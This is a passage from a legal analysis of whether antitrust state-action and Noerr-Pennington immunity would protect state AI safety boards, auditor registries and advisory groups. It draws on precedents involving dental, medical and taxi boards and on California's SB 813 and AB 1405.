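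Sovereign immunity does not prevent a private party from asking a federal court to order state officials not to violate federal law in the future. Sparks held that state-action immunity barred such an antitrust claim against the board, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Medical Board Immune from Antitrust Suit Over Alternative Medicine Services* (2017). Texas law gave the board broad power to regulate doctors, which satisfied the clear-articulation requirement. The state also supervised the board's disciplinary cases, because an administrative law judge heard them and a court could review the result.

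The two Texas cases differ mostly in what the board had done. Teladoc challenged a general rule that did not need a disinterested official's approval, while Allibone challenged a proceeding against one doctor, in which someone from outside the board would hear the evidence. Manatt's *Texas Medical Board Immune From Antitrust Suit* concluded that immunity may cover some of a board's acts but not others.

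That distinction is sensible, but part of Sparks's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Teladoc ruling. There, Judge Pitman found court appeals from the same board's disciplinary decisions too deferential to count as supervision. The FTC took a similar view of Louisiana's enforcement six months after Sparks ruled. Review by the administrative law judge supports the result better, if the judge can stop a punishment on its merits rather than merely advise the board. The disagreement remains unresolved because Pitman and Sparks sat in the same court and neither ruling binds the other judges there.

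If an AI board controlled by developers' employees orders a startup to withdraw a model, and an independent judge hears the evidence and can cancel the order, the board would have a reasonable claim to immunity for that order. That alone would not make the testing rule behind it immune. The judge may consider only whether the startup broke the rule, not whether the rule should exist, so a board could still use the rule to exclude a competitor.

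Sovereign immunity also protects a state board less than Allibone's defeat suggests. It does not stop the federal government from suing, so it did not help the boards in North Carolina and Louisiana. In Georgia it protected the dental board, but SmileDirectClub had also sued the members as individuals. The trial judge dismissed the company's claims against them for compensatory damages but let the antitrust claim continue. An engineer asked to join an AI board might reasonably worry about being sued personally, even if the state would win a suit against the board.

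### Uber and the St. Louis taxi commission

Of these disputes, the one over taxis looks most like a fight between AI companies. In September 2015, Uber and some of its riders and drivers sued the Metropolitan Taxicab Commission of St. Louis, which would not let Uber's cheaper service operate. According to JD Supra, the plaintiffs said that the commission consisted of active market participants, and they also sued the cab companies affiliated with its members. Fortune (2015) observed that the commission could once have easily defeated such a complaint by claiming immunity, but that the North Carolina decision had made this much harder.

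The commission argued that it needed no supervision because market participants did not control it. Dentists had held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's board, but the makeup of the St. Louis commission left the question of control open to dispute. Skadden (2015) thought the case raised the same questions about control that Justice Alito had posed in his dissent.

Judge Henry Autrey refused to grant immunity in October 2016 because the commission had not met the active supervision requirement. MLex's *Uber's antitrust suit against St. Louis taxi commission survives immunity challenge* (2016) reported that he dismissed the claims against the taxi companies but let the plaintiffs file a new complaint. This was another ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it did not establish that the taxi industry controlled the commission. The plaintiffs dropped the suit in December 2017, according to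 the court docket on Law360, and the court never gave a fuller answer to Alito.

The ruling is still relevant to AI boards because it weakens the argument that Kennedy's word "occupation" limits the 2015 decision to licensed professions. Autrey applied the supervision requirement to a commission that decided which transport businesses could compete and had excluded a technology company that sold an existing service in a new way. An AI board that refuses to let a new developer sell its models would be fairly similar, though one trial judge's ruling is modest support.

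It also suggests that a local body may not be treated like a city. Eau Claire needed no state supervision for its sewage policy, but a regional commission with industry members might need it, even if it does local work. A city's AI commission might also need it if developers' employees controlled the commission.

A 2018 ruling against Seattle showed that even a city can't pass its antitrust exemption on to private parties. Seattle had adopted an ordinance that let independent drivers bargain together over the fees they paid companies such as Uber and Lyft for referring passengers, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued. Justia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle* (2018) explains that the Ninth Circuit, which covers most of the western states, rejected the city's claim of immunity for two reasons. Washington State had not clearly expressed a policy of letting drivers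 fix those fees, and the arrangement lacked the active supervision it needed because the drivers were private parties.

A city council could probably set a standard fee for the auditors who test AI models if state law clearly allowed it. If the council instead let the auditors agree on the fee among themselves, the Seattle ruling suggests that the state would also need to supervise them.

### Whether a board can appeal at once

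State boards that lose on immunity have tried to appeal before trial, with little success. Louisiana's board tried twice, first by asking the Fifth Circuit to review the FTC's 2018 ruling directly. The court dismissed the petition in 2019 because the FTC Act lets appeals courts review cease-and-desist orders, and the FTC had not yet issued one, according to Justia's *Louisiana Real Estate Appraisers Board v. FTC* (2019). Niesel (2025) noted in *The Collateral Order Doctrine's Administrative Odyssey* that few courts have considered whether the exception for urgent appeals applies when a statute limits review in this way.

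The board then sued in a federal trial court, which paused the FTC's case. The Fifth Circuit lifted the pause in October 2020, holding that the board did not meet the conditions for suing an agency before its final decision (Justia, *Louisiana Real Estate Appraisers Board v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2020). In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the board asked the Supreme Court to decide when public bodies can immediately appeal a denial of immunity. The settlement ended the case with that question unresolved.

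Georgia's dentists at first had more favorable precedent, because the Eleventh Circuit was the only federal appeals court that let even private parties appeal immediately. Judge Adalberto Jordan, a member of the 2020 panel, followed the court's precedents but wrote separately that they were mistaken. The full court agreed with him in *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle* (July 20, 2021), and Jordan wrote its opinion.

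Jordan reasoned that the justices in *Parker* merely interpreted a statute. He concluded that state-action immunity is an ordinary defense, despite its name, and that an appeals court can still enforce it after a trial by throwing out the verdict. The Justice Department and the FTC had made the same argument in the Teladoc appeal, and they supported SmileDirectClub in their *En Banc Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* (2021).

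Several states had warned the court that the cost of litigation would have a "chilling effect" on regulation. Chief Judge William Pryor doubted it because boards had rarely used these appeals. His answer is reasonable, but a board may settle or drop a rule because it expects years of litigation, and the number of past appeals would not show how often that happens. The risk is probably greater for a new AI board with a small budget than for a medical board that collects fees from every doctor in the state.

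Nine days later the Eleventh Circuit (2021) applied the decision to members of Alabama's dental board, who had also tried to appeal. The Fourth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits had already refused such appeals. The main contrary ruling is the Fifth Circuit's 1996 decision to allow one by a local public body, but the full Fifth Circuit partly retreated from its reasoning three years later. The Fifth Circuit also refuses immediate appeals by private parties. That could matter for an industry-controlled board in Texas or Louisiana. Jordan described Georgia's board members as private parties, and a court that took the same view would probably send that board's members to trial.

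Appeals courts everywhere may still choose to hear an early appeal if the trial judge certifies that the ruling involves a disputed legal question that could shorten the case. The question of whether the 2015 decision covers a board that regulates AI companies might qualify, because a court could answer it without hearing witnesses. A dispute over whether a governor really reviewed a testing rule would not qualify, because the parties would have to go through the governor's files and the board members' emails, and the members might have to explain under oath why they preferred a $10 million test to a cheaper one.

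## State AI safety bodies and the seats they give to industry

SB 813, the California bill on private AI auditors, became law on September 9, 2026. By then legislators had tried four arrangements for running the scheme, each with a different role for AI companies, so the tests for market participants and control have a different result for each version. Those results, like the ones for the other bodies described here, are inferred from cases about dentists, appraisers and taxis.

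### Private certifiers under the Attorney General

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill to make occupational therapists keep patients' records longer, according to the successive texts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, replaced that text with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), private bodies that would certify AI models and applications as safe. The state's Attorney General would have to designate at least one MRO, and each designation would last three years.

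According to *SB 813* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2025 hearing, certification would have protected a model's developers and users from most injury lawsuits unless they had misbehaved intentionally. In the committee's example, a company notices serious problems with certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the developer liable. McNerney agreed to weaken this protection so that a court would only presume that the developer had taken due care, and the family could offer evidence to the contrary.

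Even the weaker version would have given certified developers an advantage over rivals, so an MRO that refused to certify a newcomer's model could have harmed competition. Because the MROs were private, they would have needed both a clear state policy and active state supervision to qualify for antitrust immunity. The Attorney General could reject an applicant's plan but not modify it. After designating an MRO, the Attorney General could only revoke the designation, and only on limited grounds. No state official could have reversed a refusal to certify a particular model. Oregon's Health Division similarly had no power to reverse hospital committees' decisions in the Astoria case.

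The Senate Judiciary Committee was also worried about the MROs' independence. Each would have audited its own ties to the AI industry and reported the results to the Attorney General. MROs that competed for developers' business would have had a reason to lower their standards. Fathom, the group promoting the bill, estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify.

### A commission that barred industry employees

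In January 2026 McNerney dropped the MROs and the presumption of due care. The new version would create an eight-member California AI Standards and Safety Commission to designate private auditors, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The governor would appoint six members. The Attorney General and the Director of Emergency Services, or people they chose, would fill the other two seats.

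One of the governor's appointees had to understand frontier models, and another had to understand the AI of small companies. But members could not work for an AI developer or deployer during their term. They also could not own shares in a company whose business was largely AI development, except through a mutual fund or exchange-traded fund. After leaving the commission, they had to wait a year before taking a job with an IVO.

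These rules address most of the hard cases about who counts as a market participant. A former employee of a frontier developer could have joined only after selling any shares in the company, while a teacher with a pension fund could have joined without selling anything. The commission would probably not have needed active supervision, because it would have had no developers' employees or large shareholders. It would have come close to following the FTC staff's 2015 advice to fill a board with people who have no financial interest in what it regulates.

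The rules did not expressly ban members from running an IVO while they served, although a general ban on "incompatible" occupations would probably have covered that. The rules may also have been too strict. The bill defined a deployer as anyone who makes an AI model operational in the state, which could include a university that gives its students a chatbot. Read literally, the ban might have disqualified the professors meant to fill a seat for educational and research institutions.

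A commission with no industry members would not have made the IVOs immune, because they would still have been private organizations deciding for themselves which models to certify, and the commission could not modify their plans either. *SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) quotes Fathom praising "sector-led, state-enabled governance" and comparing the IVOs with the private board that writes American accounting standards. Such an arrangement may work well, but the IVOs, like the MROs, would have needed active supervision to be immune.

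### Seven seats, two of them for business

The Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7, and in June 2026 McNerney rewrote it again. The new version gave the commission seven members and moved it to the Business and Consumer Services Agency. It also dropped the ban on industry employees and reserved two seats for AI businesses. Industry groups had complained in 2025 that the scheme excluded their members, but their complaint was about the MROs.

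After a hearing on July 1, the seats were as follows:

- A representative of a business that develops or deploys AI and has more than 100 workers, whom the governor would appoint.
- A representative of a similar business with fewer than 100 workers, also the governor's choice.
- An academic with experience researching AI safety, also the governor's choice.
- An accountant with experience providing assurance services related to AI, also the governor's choice. Assurance means checking a company's systems or reports so that other people can rely on them.
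- A representative of civil society, whom the Speaker of the Assembly would appoint.
- A representative of workers' interests, whom the Senate Rules Committee would appoint.
- The Attorney General or a designee.

The bill originally had the governor choose five of the seven members. Encode, an advocacy group, asked for the legislature to have a meaningful share of the appointments, and McNerney agreed to give it two, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 813* (2026). If another bill, AB 1709, had passed and created an e-Safety Advisory Commission, that commission would have done the work instead, and the seven seats would not have been created.

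The commission would have written two sets of standards for auditing AI. Auditors would have used the "minimum compliance" standards to test whether a system met the requirements of state law, and the "advanced safety" standards to test whether it went well beyond them. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called these standards voluntary in its announcement, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards*. The commission would also have written the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending an auditor's registration.

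Nobody had the job of reviewing this work. The agency would have designated the IVOs, but the bill gave its secretary no power to veto or change the commission's criteria. The Attorney General had one of the seven votes and could be outvoted, so that seat did not amount to supervision. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill was unclear about whether the standards had to go through the state's usual rulemaking procedure. That procedure would have let companies comment and sue, but similar safeguards did not count as active supervision in the Teladoc case. If market participants controlled the commission, it would probably have had no immunity.

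### Counting the seats

On a narrow reading, only the two business representatives were active market participants, and two of seven members cannot pass or block a measure at a full meeting. Even two may be an overcount, because both seats were open to companies that only deploy AI. The governor could have chosen a bank and a small law firm that buy their models from other companies, and ordinary customers probably do not count as active market participants.

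A broader reading depends on what the commission would have regulated. Its clearest power was over auditors, because it would have set the requirements for keeping a registration or becoming an IVO. The accountant would therefore have been the member most like the dentists on North Carolina's board. If the commission had required every IVO to employ a certified public accountant, accounting firms could have complied at no cost. But a small laboratory that attacks models to find their weaknesses might have had to hire someone it did not need or leave the market.

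The July amendments made this seat riskier. The June version gave it to the president of the California Board of Accountancy or the president's designee. The president holds a public office, though they may also practice accounting. The July version required somebody who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and had sold AI assurance or a similar service. That person would have known much more about the work, but would probably have had more to gain from the rules.

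The two business members are less of a concern in a dispute about auditors. Their companies would have bought audits, and buyers usually want more competition among sellers. A court that looked at one market at a time might therefore count one participant when an excluded auditor sued and two when an excluded AI developer sued. But the commission's standards would have affected both markets. Allensworth argues that members of boards that regulate several occupations can trade votes over time, which supports counting all three members together.

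The academic could be the fourth market participant. A research grant from a frontier developer would probably not make the academic one, but a large shareholding in the developer probably would, and the July version had no rule against owning shares. There would therefore be four participants only if a court treated research funding as a market stake or the governor appointed a professor with a financial interest in an AI company.

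The July version did not set a quorum or a voting rule. Suppose that four members made a quorum, that a majority of those present decided, and that all the participants attended.

| Who counts as a participant | Number | All seven vote (four votes needed) | Only four vote (three votes needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two business representatives | 2 | Cannot pass or block a measure | Can block a measure |
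| Those two and the accountant | 3 | Cannot pass or block a measure | Can pass or block a measure |
| Those three and the academic | 4 | Can pass or block a measure | Can pass or block a measure |

The commission would have needed supervision for everything if it had four participants. With three, whether it needed supervision would have depended on attendance, because the three would have outvoted the rest whenever two of the other four members missed a meeting. With two, it would have needed supervision only if a court treated a veto at a thinly attended meeting as control.

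A state would probably have been safest planning for a count of three. The accountant would have had a license and experience in a service that the commission regulated, while the academic might have owned no shares. But the count could have exceeded four, because the bill would have let the Speaker give the civil society seat to someone from an organization that wanted to become an IVO, as Fathom had wanted to become an MRO.

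Clear articulation would also have been an obstacle to an immunity claim. In the July text, the legislature declared its intent to support safe AI "while preserving innovation, competition, and California's leadership." A lawyer for the state could have argued that some exclusion follows naturally from setting standards for auditors. But a judge would have had difficulty finding a policy of displacing competition in a law whose stated aims included preserving it, especially since the standards were voluntary.

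### How the commission disappeared

The Assembly Appropriations Committee's August 13 list, *Suspense File Hearing* (2026), recorded one change to SB 813, the removal of "contingency language". Before that change, the bill would have taken effect only if a companion bill, AB 1405, also passed. The list did not mention the commission.

Eleven days later, amendments deleted the commission and both sets of standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to McNerney the next day that the amendments "appropriately" removed them. It still opposed the bill, and it did not explain in its letter why the legislature had made the change.

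The Chamber of Commerce had made the most detailed case against the commission in July. It argued that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for AI in health care, finance, transportation and many other fields. Established standards organizations bring together thousands of experts, who often work for years. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that McNerney could address the problem by making the commission more fully part of the existing agency, or by having working groups develop individual standards and recommend them to the commission.

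The law that passed relies on an agency and working groups, so these concerns about expertise plausibly contributed to the change. But neither the amended text nor McNerney's statement when the governor signed the bill gives a reason, and the committee's July analysis does not mention antitrust immunity. The only antitrust risk mentioned in the 2025 and January 2026 versions was from auditors collecting information from rival developers. Connecting the commission's removal with the Supreme Court's decision about dentists would be a guess.

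### What California enacted

Under the final version of SB 813, officials make the decisions and no company has a vote. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency, a state department that oversees government technology, must write requirements for IVO applicants, criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

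The agency must convene working groups to advise it on standards, procedures and criteria, and must report their findings to the legislature. The groups have to include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". California therefore still gives developers' employees a place, but without the votes they would have had in July.

That change makes active market participants much easier to count. If the agency's decision-makers are salaried officials with no stake in AI, there are none, however many engineers join the working groups. The agency could then rely on the Supreme Court's 1985 remark that state agencies probably do not need supervision. Its position would be weaker if officials approved every draft from the groups without understanding it. The FTC's staff might then ask who was really in control, even though the engineers would still have no votes.

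The law leaves unclear who identifies the standards for AI audits. If somebody sues over harm that an AI system caused, the fact that an auditor followed "a standard identified under this chapter" in an audit is relevant to the case but does not settle it. The Business Software Alliance objected that the bill did not specify who identifies these standards or how. The law directs the working groups to give input on identifying them, and the agency may well make the final choice. If it does not, and a court accepts whatever standards the groups put forward, engineers from competing developers will have more influence than the law appears to give them.

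The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before selling or using AI in California. Its exclusionary effect is on auditors, because a company that fails to become an IVO may lose customers to one that succeeds. The August 24 version of the bill said that an IVO could not depend financially on the company it assessed. The final version lets an IVO accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

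### The auditor registry

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, contains a stronger power. It requires the Government Operations Agency to create a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

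The registry resembles an occupational license more closely than anything in SB 813 does. An accounting firm or testing laboratory will not be able to do this work legally without a registration, just as a person cannot practice dentistry without a license. California could make a better argument for clear articulation for the registry than for SB 813, since the legislature itself has excluded unregistered auditors from the market.

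The law assigns the registry to an agency, so industry again has no votes unless the agency delegates the decisions to a panel of auditors. If a board of practicing AI auditors ran the registry, it would have the same problem as North Carolina's dental board, because its members could profit by making registration expensive for newcomers.

The Business Software Alliance opposed both laws, partly because international standards for AI were still developing. OpenAI, one of its members, supported them, Xinhua reported. This disagreement illustrates why a court should be cautious about treating everyone who works in AI as a single bloc, even if it ultimately counts them together.

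### The Board of Frontier Models

The California legislature approved a more powerful board in 2024 as part of SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed the bill. Under its final version, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve certain regulations before they took effect, including updates to the computing power threshold for models covered by the law.

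The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to state senate confirmation. One of those five had to come from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, the programmers and companies that publish software or models for anyone to use. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two members each, and the bill reserved none of those four seats for industry.

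The industry member would almost certainly have counted as a market participant if a developer employed them. The open-source member might also have counted if they worked for a company that publishes its models, because such a company competes with developers that keep theirs secret. A volunteer who maintains free software probably has no stake in the market. The bill therefore guaranteed at most two market participants among nine members. With a quorum of five and decisions by simple majority, those two could not have passed or blocked a measure on their own. Market participants could have done so only if the legislature or the governor had appointed more industry employees to the other seats.

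The board would also have had less opportunity for self-dealing than its powers suggest. The Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations, and the board would have approved or rejected them. Even a board full of developers' employees could not have imposed a rule that state officials had not proposed. In California's raisin program, the growers wrote the draft and the state approved it, but in both cases nothing could take effect without a decision by the state.

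That protection would not have stopped a board controlled by industry from refusing every regulation until the agency wrote one it liked. Under the bill, no official could have overridden a refusal, so the agency would not have supervised the board's veto. The risk was remote because the bill reserved only two seats for industry, but it would be serious if a future legislature copied the design and gave developers five seats.

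### Advisers in Texas and a task force with OpenAI

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 created an AI council with almost no power over companies. The governor appoints three of its seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the state house appoint two each. Members come from the public and need expertise in a relevant field such as AI, data privacy or law. The act doesn't reserve seats for AI companies or bar their employees from serving.

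State officials could therefore fill a majority of the council with developers' employees. The council would then meet the test for control, but a court would have little to supervise because the act does not let the council issue binding rules or guidance. The council studies AI, reports to the legislature and trains government employees. The act also assigns it the subject of regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies, which would give members employed by those companies a conflict of interest.

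Frontier developers have their clearest role in a task force that North Carolina and Utah announced in November 2025. The two states' attorneys general, Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, launched it with OpenAI and Microsoft. The Attorney General Alliance, an association of attorneys general, is also a member. The task force will develop voluntary guardrails for AI developers, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. It will also identify emerging problems and provide a standing forum to track AI and coordinate responses, according to National Law Review's *North Carolina + Utah Governors Launch Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025), where the word "Governors" in the headline is an error for attorneys general.

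OpenAI and Microsoft are active market participants under any reading of the term. Whether they control the task force depends on who else belongs to it and how it makes decisions, but a court would probably reject an immunity claim before reaching that issue. This is because two attorneys general announced the project, and a state policy to displace competition would have to be expressed in a statute, not just announced by an official.

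A supervisor has to check a decision against state policy, and "voluntary guardrails" give an attorney general no policy to check against. If OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in the task force on a safeguard that smaller rivals could not afford, Jackson's approval would probably not make the agreement immune from antitrust law. The attorneys general would otherwise be plausible supervisors, because they hold public office, do not sell AI, and could reject a guardrail that looked more useful for excluding competitors than for protecting children. In this respect the task force is better off than the July version of California's commission, which had industry votes and no reviewer.

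The table compares the main bodies. A reviewer here means somebody outside the body who can examine its decisions.

| Body | Powers | Industry's place | Who appoints or designates | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, 2025 version | MROs certify AI, which helps developers in lawsuits | MROs are private and set their own boards | Attorney General | Attorney General, who can revoke a designation but not change a plan |
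| SB 813, January 2026 | Commission designates IVOs | No seats for employees or direct shareholders of AI companies | Governor picks six of eight; two officials also sit | None named |
| SB 813, July 2026 | Commission writes audit standards and IVO criteria | Two business seats of seven, plus an accountant | Governor picks four, legislature two; Attorney General also sits | None named |
| SB 813, enacted | Agency designates IVOs | Engineers advise in working groups but do not vote | Agency convenes the groups | Agency decides; legislature receives a report |
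| AB 1405, enacted | Agency registers auditors; others may not do covered audits | No voting seats | No appointed board | Agency decides |
| SB 1047 board, vetoed | Approves regulations before they take effect | One industry and one open-source seat of nine | Governor picks five, legislature four | None for a veto, though the agency writes the regulations |
| Texas AI council | Advice, reports and training | Seven seats, none reserved for industry or closed to it | Governor picks three, lieutenant governor and speaker two each | None needed for binding rules, which it cannot make |
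| Attorneys general's task force | Develops voluntary guardrails | OpenAI and Microsoft are members | Two attorneys general | No formal review announced |

Industry's share of seats does not reliably show which of these bodies most needed supervision. OpenAI and Microsoft have a prominent place in the task force, but it cannot order anyone to do anything. The July version of California's commission had only two seats for AI businesses, but its members would have written the criteria for which auditors could call themselves IVOs. AB 1405 gives the state the most direct power to exclude sellers and gives industry no votes, which is the safest combination for immunity.

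### Ohio, Connecticut and Illinois

Other states have considered similar schemes. TechNet, a technology trade association, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in mid-2026 that Ohio's HB 628 proposed IVOs and that Connecticut's SB 5 included a pilot program. TechNet worried that developers would face incompatible "best practices" in different states. Immunity under each scheme depends mainly on who decides which auditors qualify. An agency that chooses them through its own officials would be in much the same position as California's. A panel of established auditors would be closer to North Carolina's dental board, even in a pilot program.

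Illinois requires audits of AI developers without having created a board to oversee them, so there are no seats for industry members. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July 2026 that requires major frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year. The version that the legislature passed applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

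But somebody still has to decide which practices are generally accepted. If developers or auditors decide that among themselves, the Illinois law may leave them with much of the influence industry members would have had on a board. The law also guarantees auditors customers among developers. If those developers prefer auditors that California has designated as IVOs, California's decisions could affect who gets work in Illinois, and an auditor it turned down would have a stronger reason to sue.

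## Advisory groups and private standard-setting bodies

An engineer from a frontier developer can help write a state's AI safety rules without joining a state board. California's SB 813 gives these engineers places in working groups that advise an agency, which makes the decisions. They can also vote in a private standard-setting body, whose standards have no legal force until a state copies one into law or rewards companies for following it. Engineers might propose the same safety test in either place or on an industry-controlled board like North Carolina's dental board, but their exposure to antitrust law depends mostly on who decides whether to adopt it.

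| Arrangement | Who decides | What immunity covers |
|---|---|---|
| Industry advises a state agency | Officials with no stake in the market | The advice and the agency's decision, but not private deals among the advisers |
| Industry controls a public board | Active market participants | The board's decisions, if the state has clearly articulated its policy and actively supervises them |
| A private body writes a standard that a state adopts or rewards | The body's members, then the state | The state's decision to adopt the standard, but not the standard's own effect on the market |

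The leading cases concern railroads, coal, boilers and electrical wiring, so anything they imply for AI is an inference.

### Lobbying against a competitor

*Parker* protects a state that restrains competition, and a separate doctrine, Noerr-Pennington immunity, protects the people who ask it to. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt competing trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, even if the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors, and even if they had deceived the public. The justices thought that rules written for business were poorly suited to political activity.

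Four years later, *Mine Workers v. Pennington* extended the protection to lobbying of executive officials. A miners' union and large coal companies had allegedly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer. Small mines could not easily afford the wage. Small AI companies could have similar trouble affording an expensive safety test.

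The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that people who urge a restraint have "absolute immunity" from antitrust liability if the restraint results from valid government action. If engineers in a California working group recommended a $10 million test in order to keep startups out, and the agency adopted it, a startup probably could not recover its losses from them.

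This is generous to large companies, but the agency can refuse. SB 813 also directs it to consult "as appropriate" with auditors, academics, startups, labor groups and others, according to the text CalMatters publishes. That wording also lets the agency decide not to consult startups if it considers doing so inappropriate.

The immunity does not cover a sham, in which companies use a government process to harass a rival without wanting the government to act. It can protect a misleading publicity campaign, but lying to a court or in an agency proceeding may violate antitrust law. A working group falls somewhere between these settings because it advises on technical criteria but its findings also go to the legislature. An engineer who gave the agency false test results about a rival's model could not safely rely on the immunity.

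### Deals among the advisers

Noerr-Pennington covers companies' requests to the government, but not everything they do while making them. In *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that any joint effort is immune if the participants genuinely want to influence officials. Under that rule, competitors could agree on a price and escape liability by proposing it to a regulator. They could also boycott a supplier or cut their output and claim they were drawing lawmakers' attention to the industry's troubles.

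Suppose the engineers in a working group think AI audits cost too much. They may jointly ask the agency to cap auditors' fees, but they may not agree that their companies will refuse to pay more than the proposed cap until the agency decides. The request has no effect unless officials act on it, while the agreement lowers auditors' income immediately, without any state decision. For the same reason, the engineers' employers could not safely agree to delay releasing their models until the $10 million test is ready, or to boycott auditors who refuse to use it.

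The immunity does cover harm that is incidental to an honest argument. If an engineer tells the working group that an auditor's method misses dangerous behavior, and the auditor loses customers who hear about it, the lost business is probably incidental to the advice. The damage that the railroads' campaign did to the truckers' reputation was incidental in much the same way. But the immunity would not cover a later agreement among the engineers' companies to stop using the auditor.

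### Advice that an agency adopts without review

An agency with few technical staff might publish a working group's draft unchanged. The state would argue that salaried officials still made the decision. The Supreme Court's 1985 footnote suggests that an ordinary agency does not need supervision, and *Omni* discourages judges from examining why officials agreed with a company. On that view, the agency's decision is immune if state law clearly articulates the policy behind it, and the working group's engineers are immune for requesting it.

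A startup would answer that officials who sign whatever they receive have not decided anything. California could not protect wine producers' prices from antitrust law by enforcing them, and Wisconsin could not protect title insurers' rates by failing to reject them. But in both cases, state law let private companies set the prices. If a statute gives the decision to an agency and one of its officials actually makes it, the state has the better argument, though a written explanation of the decision would make the state's position much safer.

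The state's position is far weaker if the draft takes effect without any official decision. In *Continental Ore* (1962), the Canadian government had put a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide in charge of wartime vanadium purchases. A rival complained that the subsidiary used this power to shut it out of the market. The Supreme Court refused to treat the exclusion as protected lobbying because there was no sign that any Canadian official had approved it.

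The same problem could arise under SB 813, which doesn't make clear who identifies the standards for AI audits. If the working groups' choices automatically became the standards, the engineers in those groups would need active state supervision.

### A letter about boilers

In a private standard-setting body, members usually make the decisions. Sagers (2018) observes that at least a few of them ordinarily have a financial stake in the body's work. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, published over 400 codes and standards. These were advisory, but 46 states had adopted its boiler code.

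In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how one company had used that code against a competitor. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for a device that prevents explosions by cutting off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

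John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He met with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and the two helped draft a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied the code. They worded it to get a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. An ASME employee followed the usual routine and forwarded the letter to Hardin, who answered it. Hardin avoided showing his answer to the rest of the subcommittee by calling it "unofficial."

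The answer wrongly implied that time delays were unsafe. A cutoff installed high enough on the boiler could wait briefly and still act before the water got too low. The ASME employee signed the letter without checking it, and it went out on ASME's stationery. McDonnell & Miller then told its sales staff to inform customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 ASME wrote that its code did not prohibit time delays. The letter also confirmed the intent of the original answer and ended with a warning that James had suggested. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the dispute in 1974, an ASME committee investigated but did not discover James's role, and it decided that all of the society's officials had acted properly. James's role became public when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets,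 except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

By then the other defendants had settled, and ASME argued that it should not have to pay for a scheme that did not benefit it. The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable anyway, because James and Hardin had acted with "apparent authority." Customers trusted the letter because it seemed to come from ASME. The justices also considered how to prevent such schemes. If ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason to learn as little as possible about its volunteers.

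James did not have to change the text of the code. This matters for AI because safety standards often use general terms, such as "adequate" testing, that somebody has to interpret for a particular model. A standard-setting body could give every interest a vote on the text and still let one developer's employee answer questions about what it means.

### A packed vote on plastic pipe

The National Fire Protection Association, another private body, publishes the National Electrical Code. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, and the company Indian Head wanted it to approve plastic conduit too. The company said plastic was more flexible and cheaper to install, but there was a scientific basis for worrying that it might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. One of the association's expert panels supported the proposal, which then needed a simple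 majority at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, planned with other steel interests to defeat Indian Head's proposal. They recruited 230 new members, including a sales director's wife, and paid more than $100,000 for them to join and attend. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them.

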